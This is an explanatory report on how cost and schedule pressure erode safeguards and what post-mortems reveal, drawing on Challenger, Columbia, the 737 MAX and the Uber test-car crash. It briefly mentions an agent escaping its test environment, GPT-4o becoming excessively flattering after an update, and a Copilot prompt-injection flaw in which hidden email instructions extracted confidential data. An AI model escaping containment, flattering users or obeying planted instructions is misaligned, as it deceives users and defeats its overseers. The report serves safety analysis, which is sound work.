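# Post-mortems of AI system failures: how cost and schedule pressure lead to missing safeguards, and what reviews teach

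## What is a post-mortem, and what counts as an organisational cause?

A post-mortem is a written review, made after a failure, of what happened, why it happened and what should change. Software engineers borrowed the term from medicine to describe the study of crashed programs and broken services. O'Reilly's *Postmortems* lists other names for the document, including retrospective, root cause analysis and incident review. Companies and public bodies now also write post-mortems of failures in artificial intelligence (AI), such as when a test car kills a pedestrian or a government system bills people for debts they do not owe. These reviews nearly always find a technical fault. Decisions about time, money and staff may have led to the fault, but they leave fewer traces than a software error does.

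Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on running large online services, traces blameless reviews to health care and avionics (the electronics of aircraft), where mistakes can kill. In a blameless review, the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. Google's teams decide in advance which events call for a post-mortem, commonly outages that users notice, any loss of data, and monitoring failures that leave a person to discover the problem. Deciding in advance is useful because a review takes up working hours, and a team that is behind schedule has a motive to decide that nothing worth reviewing happened. Senior engineers then check the draft, including, among other things, whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep".

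### Incidents, near misses and failed projects

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a narrower definition. In its *Name it to tame it*, an event is an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human or other protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The difference is clearest with agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools over many steps. If an agent gets out of its test environment without causing harm, the event is an incident under this report's definition but only a hazard under the OECD's.

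A near miss, which hospitals also call a close call, is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, gives the example of a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives penicillin and does not react. NASA counts an event as a close call if it causes no injury that needs more than first aid, does less than $1,000 of damage, and has the potential to cause a mishap. It investigates all of them. The allergy example shows why this is worthwhile, because the hospital would have made the same error if the patient had died.

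People also say that an AI project failed when it never delivered anything of value, perhaps because the model was too inaccurate, the staff ignored it, or the money ran out. That is a commercial failure. The main concern here is harm, which requires a system that worked well enough for somebody to use it. Review methods do little to distinguish the two. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) lists both "schedule delay" and "mishap" as undesired outcomes, and an analyst can ask the same questions about either. But a commercial failure can prevent harm, as when managers cancel a project because it fails its safety tests, and a product that launches on time and sells well may hurt people. Rates of project failure are therefore a poor guide to rates of harm.

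### From training to use

A safeguard is any test, review, person or device meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm. AI developers put safeguards at several points between the first collection of data and daily use. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering defence-in-depth, in which safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards reduce the damage if any one of them fails. Layering also makes each safeguard easier to drop, because the others remain.

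The full assessment that followed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), divides development into six stages. In the first, developers and data workers collect and clean the training data, filtering out harmful content, duplicates, private information and dangerous knowledge. Much of this is done by hand, so a developer can save money by checking a smaller sample or trusting an automatic filter. In the second stage, pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Any later checks happen after most of that money has been spent, and the new model earns nothing from customers while they run.

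Post-training makes this raw model usable. People write example answers and rate the model's outputs, and developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Developers can save money by hiring fewer raters or stopping after fewer rounds, and a team in a hurry can also relax the specification. Engineers then integrate the model with other parts, such as web access and a filter that blocks harmful requests. A hurried team might keep the previous version's filter without checking whether it suits the new model.

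Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which test what it can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out the company's procedure. The models it covers go through tests that can run at scale and that measure proxies for the real risk. To check the results, OpenAI also uses human experts who try to make the model misbehave, and third-party evaluations that it describes as "resource-intensive". These slow and expensive checks are the obvious ones to shorten. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways of drawing out its abilities. A shorter round is likely to underestimate those abilities by more, and the low result is easy to mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

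Outside testers need time, access and a place to work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment at OpenAI's own site. A developer can cut back on such testing by inviting the testers late.

Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgement might no longer hold. The nonprofit that oversees the company also has a committee that can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the campaign group Not For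 Private Gain (2026). A company can save time on this kind of review by giving reviewers the results a day before launch, or by showing them a summary instead of the evidence.

After launch, the developer monitors use through automatic detection, human review and investigations. For some risks, monitoring is the main defence. OpenAI believes it can address influence operations and other harmful manipulation better through monitoring than through tests before release, so a cut in monitoring would leave little protection against that risk. Unlike the earlier steps, monitoring is more likely to be cut to save money than to meet a deadline, because it costs money every month and does not delay the launch.

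Outsiders seldom learn which of these steps a company has shortened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers evaluate and safeguard most advanced models, and least about models that companies use only internally.

### Proximate and organisational causes

The proximate cause is the last fault or act before the failure, such as a software error or an operator's inattention. An organisational cause is a decision, incentive, staffing level or reporting line that made the proximate cause likely or kept people from catching it. NASA uses a blown fuse as an example. When the lights go out, one person replaces the fuse, while a more careful person finds the short circuit that blew it and repairs the wire. But the wire shorted because nobody maintained the wiring, and nobody maintained it because the maintenance budget was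 too small. Until the budget increases, other circuits in the building will fail in the same way.

NASA's approach in 2003 was for analysts to keep asking why a failure happened until they reached organisational factors, reached a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors could correct, or ran out of data. Under this approach, a factor counts as a cause if correcting it would have prevented the failure. A factor that helped bring about the failure, but whose correction would not have prevented it, is only a contributing factor. Where the evidence is incomplete, the analyst may call a cause "probable" if more evidence supports it than contradicts it.

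NASA has not always followed its own advice. Both uncrewed test flights of Starliner, a spacecraft that Boeing built for the agency, had thruster failures, and a crewed mission then had problems too. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said in Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* that earlier investigations had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", treated the problem with a fix, or accepted it as an unexplained anomaly. An independent team that NASA appointed in February 2025 went further and identified three root causes. The first was NASA's own hands-off management of Boeing, which had left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft to certify it with confidence.

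*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a standard scheme that aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the supervision, and the influence of the organisation. The paper's own scheme for AI agents keeps the idea of a chain of causes but uses three different headings: the design and training of the system, the circumstances of its use, and the agent's errors in handling a task. It has no separate heading for staffing and deadlines at the developer, so an investigator who filled in only those three could explain an agent's failure thoroughly without asking why nobody had tested for it.

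### Pressure of money and pressure of time

Production pressure is the push to deliver sooner or more cheaply, whether it comes from deadlines, budgets, savings targets or rivals. It can be covert as well as open, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Production Pressures*, a commentary on a US government website about patient safety. The commentary describes an anaesthetist whom a clinic pressed to stand in at the last minute for a sick colleague. He made a mistake he had never made before, and the patient needed help with breathing for about half an hour but suffered no lasting harm. In *Production pressure and its relationship to safety*, Hashemian and Triantis (2023) review research on such pressure in systems that combine people and technology, and discuss the need for systems to monitor and control it.

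Cost pressure means too little money or too few staff, and schedule pressure means too little time. Both appear in a worked example from NASA, in which liquid nitrogen leaks from a pipe and damages equipment. The seal failed because it had not been maintained, and nobody had budgeted for writing a maintenance procedure. There were also too few inspectors to carry out the inspection. The equipment was under the pipe because the staff had not had time to put it away. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because a later deadline would not have produced a maintenance procedure, and a larger budget might not have given the staff time to move the equipment.

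How people respond to such pressure depends on the safety culture, which is how an organisation in practice weighs safety against its other aims. Every organisation has one in this sense, good or bad. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term for an ideal, a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". Its 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including an environment in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC considers these traits most important when safety conflicts with "production, schedule or cost goals".

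People can interpret the same event very differently, as an invented case shows. A company builds an assistant to answer customers' questions for a pharmacy chain. Its release checklist includes a test of dosage questions in Spanish, which takes four days. The sales department has promised a launch in three days, and the only employee who knew how to run the test left in the spring. The product manager marks the test "deferred" and launches. Two weeks later, a Spanish-speaking father asks about a medicine for his daughter. The assistant tells him the adult dose, and she spends a night in hospital.

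A post-mortem limited to the proximate cause might read, "The model misread the child's age in questions written in Spanish and returned the adult dose. Engineers have retrained it on more Spanish examples and added a filter for children's doses."

All of that could be true without making another untested release any less likely. An account of the organisational causes would begin by saying that the company had a test for this error but launched without running it. The sales department had set the launch date without asking how long testing would take. A hiring freeze had left only one person trained to run the test, and then no one. Under the checklist, the person responsible for the launch date could waive a safety test without anyone else's agreement.

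NASA's rule is awkward to apply here. If the launch had been a week later, the outcome would have been the same, because nobody was able to run the test. If the company had instead replaced the operator, three days would still have been too few. Taken separately, the deadline and the hiring freeze are therefore only contributing factors, and a reviewer who applied the rule mechanically could leave both schedule and cost pressure off the list of causes. Only the checklist clearly qualifies as a cause. If the test had been launch-blocking, meaning that the release could not go ahead until someone had run it and dealt with the result, the assistant would have stayed off the market. It makes sense to consider the deadline and the freeze together as well as separately.

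### Who writes post-mortems

The developer usually writes the first post-mortem and has the most evidence. Its staff hold the activity logs and the record of changes to the model, and can question the people who made them. OpenAI reviewed its own failure in 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering to users. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have caused the problem in combination. But developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find, and they can decide how far to investigate. OpenAI includes the root cause in its investigations of safety incidents, but says it "may" conduct a retrospective to record the lessons "if needed".

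A company may also hire outside lawyers, though the company is their client. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi business, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023.

Outside researchers are freer to choose their questions but generally have less information. The public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues examined a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They established that the instructions had got past Copilot's defences, but could not fully determine why because the design of those defences was not public.

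State investigators and public inquiries can compel people to hand over evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Australia set up a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that had raised unlawful debts against people who had received welfare payments. A royal commission can summon ministers and officials to testify.

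## How does a deadline or a budget cut turn into a missing safeguard?

The product manager in the pharmacy example knew that the Spanish test would take four days and break a promise to the sales department. It was much harder to know what harm the test would prevent. The test might have found nothing. If it had found the dosage error, engineers would have corrected it, no child would have gone to hospital, and nobody could have pointed to actual harm to justify the delay. In many decisions about checks, a delay immediately affects a budget or a schedule, and somebody has to answer for it, while the harm that a check might prevent is uncertain, lies in the future, and often falls on people outside the organisation.

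In 2002 the managers of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station briefed the head of NASA every month on progress towards a launch planned for February 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), more than half of the slides typically covered how many days of margin were left in the schedule. Managers kept no comparable running total of risk. The board judged that small increases in risk had accumulated until managers no longer knew how much risk they were taking.

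A budget cut removes safeguards less directly than a deadline does. A deadline forces someone to decide about a particular check, whereas a cut may remove the person who would have carried it out, months before anyone needs the result. The Shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before 2003. NASA reduced its safety staff on the assumption that contractors would take on more responsibility, and the Columbia accident board found one employee who held at least three safety posts at once. The cost of a check also matters because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) pointed out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, designers are more likely to include a safety feature when it costs less.

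### Rasmussen's model of drift

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how many such choices add up. It models work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first means the organisation runs out of money, crossing the second means the workload is more than the staff will accept, and crossing the third means the work is no longer safe and an accident may follow.

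Management pushes people away from the financial boundary by asking for efficiency, and staff move away from the workload boundary by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both movements lead towards the third boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Because people favour variations that save money or effort, the random motion becomes a drift. A safety campaign can push the other way, but only while it lasts, since the demands for economy never stop.

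People also have trouble seeing the third boundary. In a system with several layers of defence, dropping one layer has no immediate effect, so nobody gets a warning. Whether one team's shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts other teams have taken. Suppose one team at an AI developer shortens its tests for dangerous answers because a filter will catch them, while another team loosens the filter because the model has been refusing dangerous requests in tests. Each decision would be defensible if the other team had changed nothing.

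Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people had decided on the ship's added equipment, the loads on the trucks, the number of passengers, the docking procedure and the timetable. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see how the decisions combined. He argued that without the final mistake, some other ordinary variation would very likely have triggered the accident later.

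His evidence does not fully support that last claim. He relied on court reports of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which leave out companies that were under the same pressure and stayed safe. The model also has no units, so an investigator cannot use it to measure how close an organisation is to the boundary. It is more useful for explaining how people who each behave sensibly can together bring an organisation to that boundary.

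### What a quiet period teaches

Experience does not correct the drift because a team can skip many checks before a serious fault gets through. If each skipped check independently has a 2% chance of letting a serious fault through, the probability that *n* skipped checks all pass without trouble is 0.98*ⁿ*. This is 82% for ten checks and 45% for forty. At least one serious fault becomes more likely than not at the thirty-fifth skipped check.

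If skipping a check carries a 2% risk of a serious fault in each release, most teams that skip it ten times will release on time and have no trouble. They may well conclude that the check was a waste of time, but ten clean releases provide very little evidence about a risk this small. Even if the risk were 26% per release, about one team in twenty would get through all ten without a serious fault. Ruling out a 2% risk with the same 95% confidence would take roughly 150 clean releases, and few teams release anything that often without changing the product in between.

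A second safeguard makes the period without harm longer. If a filter catches nine out of ten of the faults that the missing check would have caught, the chance of harm falls to 0.2% per release, and there is a 92% chance that forty releases pass without harm. By then the filter may look unnecessary too. If the team removes it because of that record, which the filter helped produce, the risk rises tenfold, back to 2% per release.

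The 2% figure is invented, but it is close to the Shuttle's actual loss rate. NASA lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8%. It had flown 24 safe flights before the first loss. At a constant risk of 2% per flight, a run that long would happen 62% of the time.

### Challenger: how damage became normal

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back burning gas. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The designers assumed that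 hot gas would never touch either ring.

Cost played a part from the beginning. NASA's evaluators ranked the contractor, Morton Thiokol, last of four bidders on design and development, but officials chose it because it was the cheapest and its technical weaknesses seemed easy to correct. The Presidential Commission traced the joint's history through nine years of tests and flights. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems.

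On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Nobody mentioned this at the senior review before the third flight. A year later Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so the failure of one ring could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. The official who signed it denied that it was connected to the launch.

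When damage appeared again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still held in the laboratory. Marshall relied on this margin of 0.005 inches when it recorded that the damage was no constraint on future launches. Damage that had first been evidence that the joint did not work as designed was now treated as expected wear. Engineers also suspected that one safeguard, the leak test, was making the damage worse. Technicians had begun testing the seals with air at a higher pressure, which probably blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings.

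In July 1985, after gas had leaked past a booster's primary O-ring and eroded the backup, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved *Challenger*'s last launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

### The reversed burden of proof

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at lift-off would be about 26 °F (−3 °C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53 °F (12 °C), and soot had blown past the seals on that flight. In a telephone conference that evening, the company recommended against launching below 53 °F. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch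 against the contractor's advice, and Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify his concern, though he had been trying to get data on cold rubber since October. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer for half an hour, and one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned, they recommended launching because, according to their colleague Allan McDonald's testimony to the Presidential Commission, they had decided that the temperature data were "inconclusive".

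At an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that the boosters were safe, so inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers instead had to show that the boosters were unsafe. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, adding that he had noticed the change only days later.

They could hardly have succeeded with the evidence they had. The commission's table of earlier flights lists four with joints colder than 65 °F (18 °C). All four had damage or signs of heat at the booster joints, as did ten of the nineteen warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in nine. All four cold flights also came after the leak-test pressure was increased, which was another possible explanation. The figures neither proved that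 cold was dangerous nor showed that the launch was safe.

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is unclear, and deadlines make unclear evidence more common by leaving less time for testing. Time pressure can therefore remove a safeguard by shortening a test, whose inconclusive result then counts in favour of release.

The schedule's effect on the decision that night is less certain. Boisjoly felt that management was under great pressure to launch. Lund and another manager, Jerry Mason, remembered a calm discussion of the facts, and Mason said that the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. It is plausible to infer from Mulloy's question that the burden of proof shifted because of the schedule, but the testimony establishes only that it shifted.

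### Columbia: the February 2004 deadline

On 1 February 2003, NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, and another crew of seven. The inquiry took nearly seven months and included more than 200 formal interviews, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. By design, the tank was not supposed to shed debris, yet debris had struck the Shuttle on every flight. Engineers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem and called it "in-family", meaning within their experience.

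The deadline came from the space station, which was late and over budget. To win back the trust of the White House and Congress, NASA promised to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. Managers thought the date was realistic when they set it in 2001, and assumed they could move it if they had to. By late summer 2002, delays had used up the slack, and NASA needed ten flights in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver with a countdown to the date.

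The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, under schedule pressure, managers cut back inspections and tests, ran more tasks in parallel and planned work over the winter holidays. Seven flight controllers on *Columbia*'s last mission lacked current certification, and the board thought that managers had either been willing to tolerate this or been too busy to notice. By December 2002 the programme itself estimated that Node 2 would be a month or two late anyway. NASA kept the target date, so it was taking extra risks to meet a date it would probably miss.

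In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the tank and hit a booster. For the first time, managers did not classify a loss of foam from that part of the tank as an in-flight anomaly. They gave it the lower status of an "action", with a deadline after the next launch, and later postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers wanted them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", but without the pictures the engineers could not show that the damage was dangerous.

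Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the inquiry, said that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure and every ordinary worker had reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board sided with the workers, but wrote only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. The pressure and the dropped tests are findings, while the link from the deadline to the foam decisions is the board's judgement of what was likely.

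### Did the managers gamble?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarises Vaughan's argument that the people who approved the *Challenger* launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, because years of official analysis had supported that belief. She rejected the view that they had weighed lives against a timetable and chosen the timetable, although both cases are easy to read that way. Researchers call this opposing view the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break the rules when they stand to gain more than they lose.

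Much of the record supports Vaughan. NASA formally followed its review process before *Challenger*'s last flight, and even the six waivers were within a manager's authority. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The *Columbia* board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, since a person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA's staff judged one flight at a time. Several clean seals might follow a damaged one, and engineers were already working on a permanent repair.

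NASA did not always follow its own rules, though, and no mission met its requirement on debris. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team during *Columbia*'s flight, wrote in an email that the argument for flying after the October foam strike "was lousy then and still is". She had not objected at the meeting that accepted it. Managers like her may not have been gambling, but some of them were not confident.

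Feynman's explanation fits both the rule-following and the pressure. He wrote that when engineering work cannot keep up with the launch schedule, people alter the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so they can still certify flights in time. An inspector who later compared each decision with the criteria in force would find few violations. Replacing the managers would not help much either, because their successors would inherit the same criteria and schedule.

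### Carrying the theory over to AI developers

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika applied ideas from safety engineering to AI and listed pressure for productivity and competition among the reasons why teams cut corners. In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues focused on the organisation itself. They compared AI developers with the organisations involved in three earlier disasters and identified four mechanisms.

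| Mechanism | Historical case | Proposed counterpart at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*: a launch schedule that had already slipped | Competition between a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | *Challenger*: flights that survived damage to the seals | Good test scores and trouble-free releases as evidence of safety |
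| Structural secrecy, or information lost between departments and levels | Three Mile Island: faults that operators worked around without reporting them | Safety findings that never reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX: Boeing staff acting for the regulator | Companies that write, run and enforce their own evaluations |

In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. Staff had handled small faults with improvised fixes for years, until their daily practice differed greatly from official procedure. On the day of the accident, confusing readings led the operators to misunderstand the reactor's condition.

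The Boeing case is closer to software development. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old aircraft because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new one, and because certification as a variant spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down. Engineers first meant it for rare situations, but later gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. Someone judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis for the regulator, whose managers had overruled their own engineers.

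The resemblance is strongest in this last respect. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which tests to run and what result is good enough, and the company that decides is also the one a delay would hurt. The problem of the quiet period applies too. A developer that has released several models without a catastrophe has learned about as much as the team that skipped ten checks, and perhaps less, because each new model can do things the last one could not. A good record misled NASA even though the Shuttle's joints stayed roughly the same from flight to flight.

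Other parts of the comparison are weaker. An engineer could measure an O-ring against a specification, but a developer often has no agreed standard for how a model should behave, so it is hard to say what counts as deviance. Barkett and colleagues accept this and argue that it makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the norm. Unlike NASA, developers may have millions of people using a new model within days, so common faults show up quickly, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it. This helps much less with rare, severe failures, and not at all once outsiders have downloaded the model.

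The pressure also differs. NASA's date was fixed and nominally its own, and an administrator could have moved it. A developer racing a rival often does not know when the rival will release, so it can only guess how much a week's delay would hurt it. That uncertainty might make delay easier to defend, or it might make every week feel like the last chance to release first.

Barkett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI developers are drifting. They chose their three disasters because the records were good, and three cases cannot show how often such pressure ends in failure. Revisions to safety policies and the departures of safety researchers fit their theory, but would also fit companies that are learning. To tell the two apart, they propose looking at how safety policies change. A learning company's changes should follow new information about safety and make its thresholds stricter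 or more precise, while a drifting company's changes should follow moves by competitors and make the wording more permissive. Nobody has yet carried out this comparison across the industry, although the old versions of many policies are public.

A developer can sometimes postpone a release and still fall into this pattern. In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded its whole fleet over faults that technicians had found during maintenance, because everyone recognised them as dangerous, but it Continued to give the foam a lower status.

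Barkett and colleagues also say their analogy is limited because people in AI safety know far more about these risks than NASA did at a comparable stage. The loss of *Columbia* is a reason to doubt how much that knowledge protects them. Before the shuttle's last flight, NASA had the *Challenger* commission's report, had reorganised its management in response, and could have read Vaughan's book, published in 1996.

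## What did the investigation of Uber's fatal test-car crash find?

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

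The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings 20 months after the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It reconstructed what the software did and examined how Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, ran its tests. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability.

### The last 5.6 seconds

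The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. At 44 mph (71 km/h), the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. Uber's system recorded no sensor failures during the trip, and it tracked her until the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
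| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and travelling along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
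| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay before braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; an alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown is due to begin |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not work out which way she was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lanes. For about four seconds she walked towards the car's path while the software predicted that she would stay out of it.

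The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described it as unable to classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near one. In its final report, however, the NTSB said the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere and might predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies to train them for this. Uber had therefore foreseen the hazard and was relying on the operator to deal with it.

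### Why the car did not brake

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, as designed, held off braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". Its engineers were worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

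After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. The software limited braking to 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and limited how quickly it could increase. If a crash was unavoidable within those limits, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

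The delay alone may have mattered less than the limits on braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had started braking immediately but within those limits.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

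Those results come from Volvo and assume perfect sensors. Volvo also designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

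Each of these choices had an engineering reason but left the operator with more to do. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing other safeguards without fully replacing them. It did not treat the misclassification alone as the failure, because software under development makes mistakes.

### One operator and few checks

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it run more test cars. Vasquez had started training for the passenger seat and switched to working alone on 25 October.

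The NTSB concluded that the tablet had made recording easier, but that a lone operator still had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road. The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention. A colleague beside her might well have kept Vasquez from watching a show, but the investigation could not establish that.

Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, and the recording from that night shows the kind of inattention that a check of the footage could have revealed. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On an earlier lap, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four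 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to avoid hitting her.

Supervisors rarely watched these recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Uber knew that some operators broke its ban on phones, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Vasquez had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of her before the crash.

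The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and judging their risks.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because her phone had distracted her. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine.

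The probable cause is close to what this report calls a proximate cause. Most of the organisational causes come under "contributing", so anyone who reads only the first line will miss them. Research on automation has consistently found that people are very poor at watching for rare failures, so a different operator might well have become inattentive too.

### What the earlier incidents could have taught

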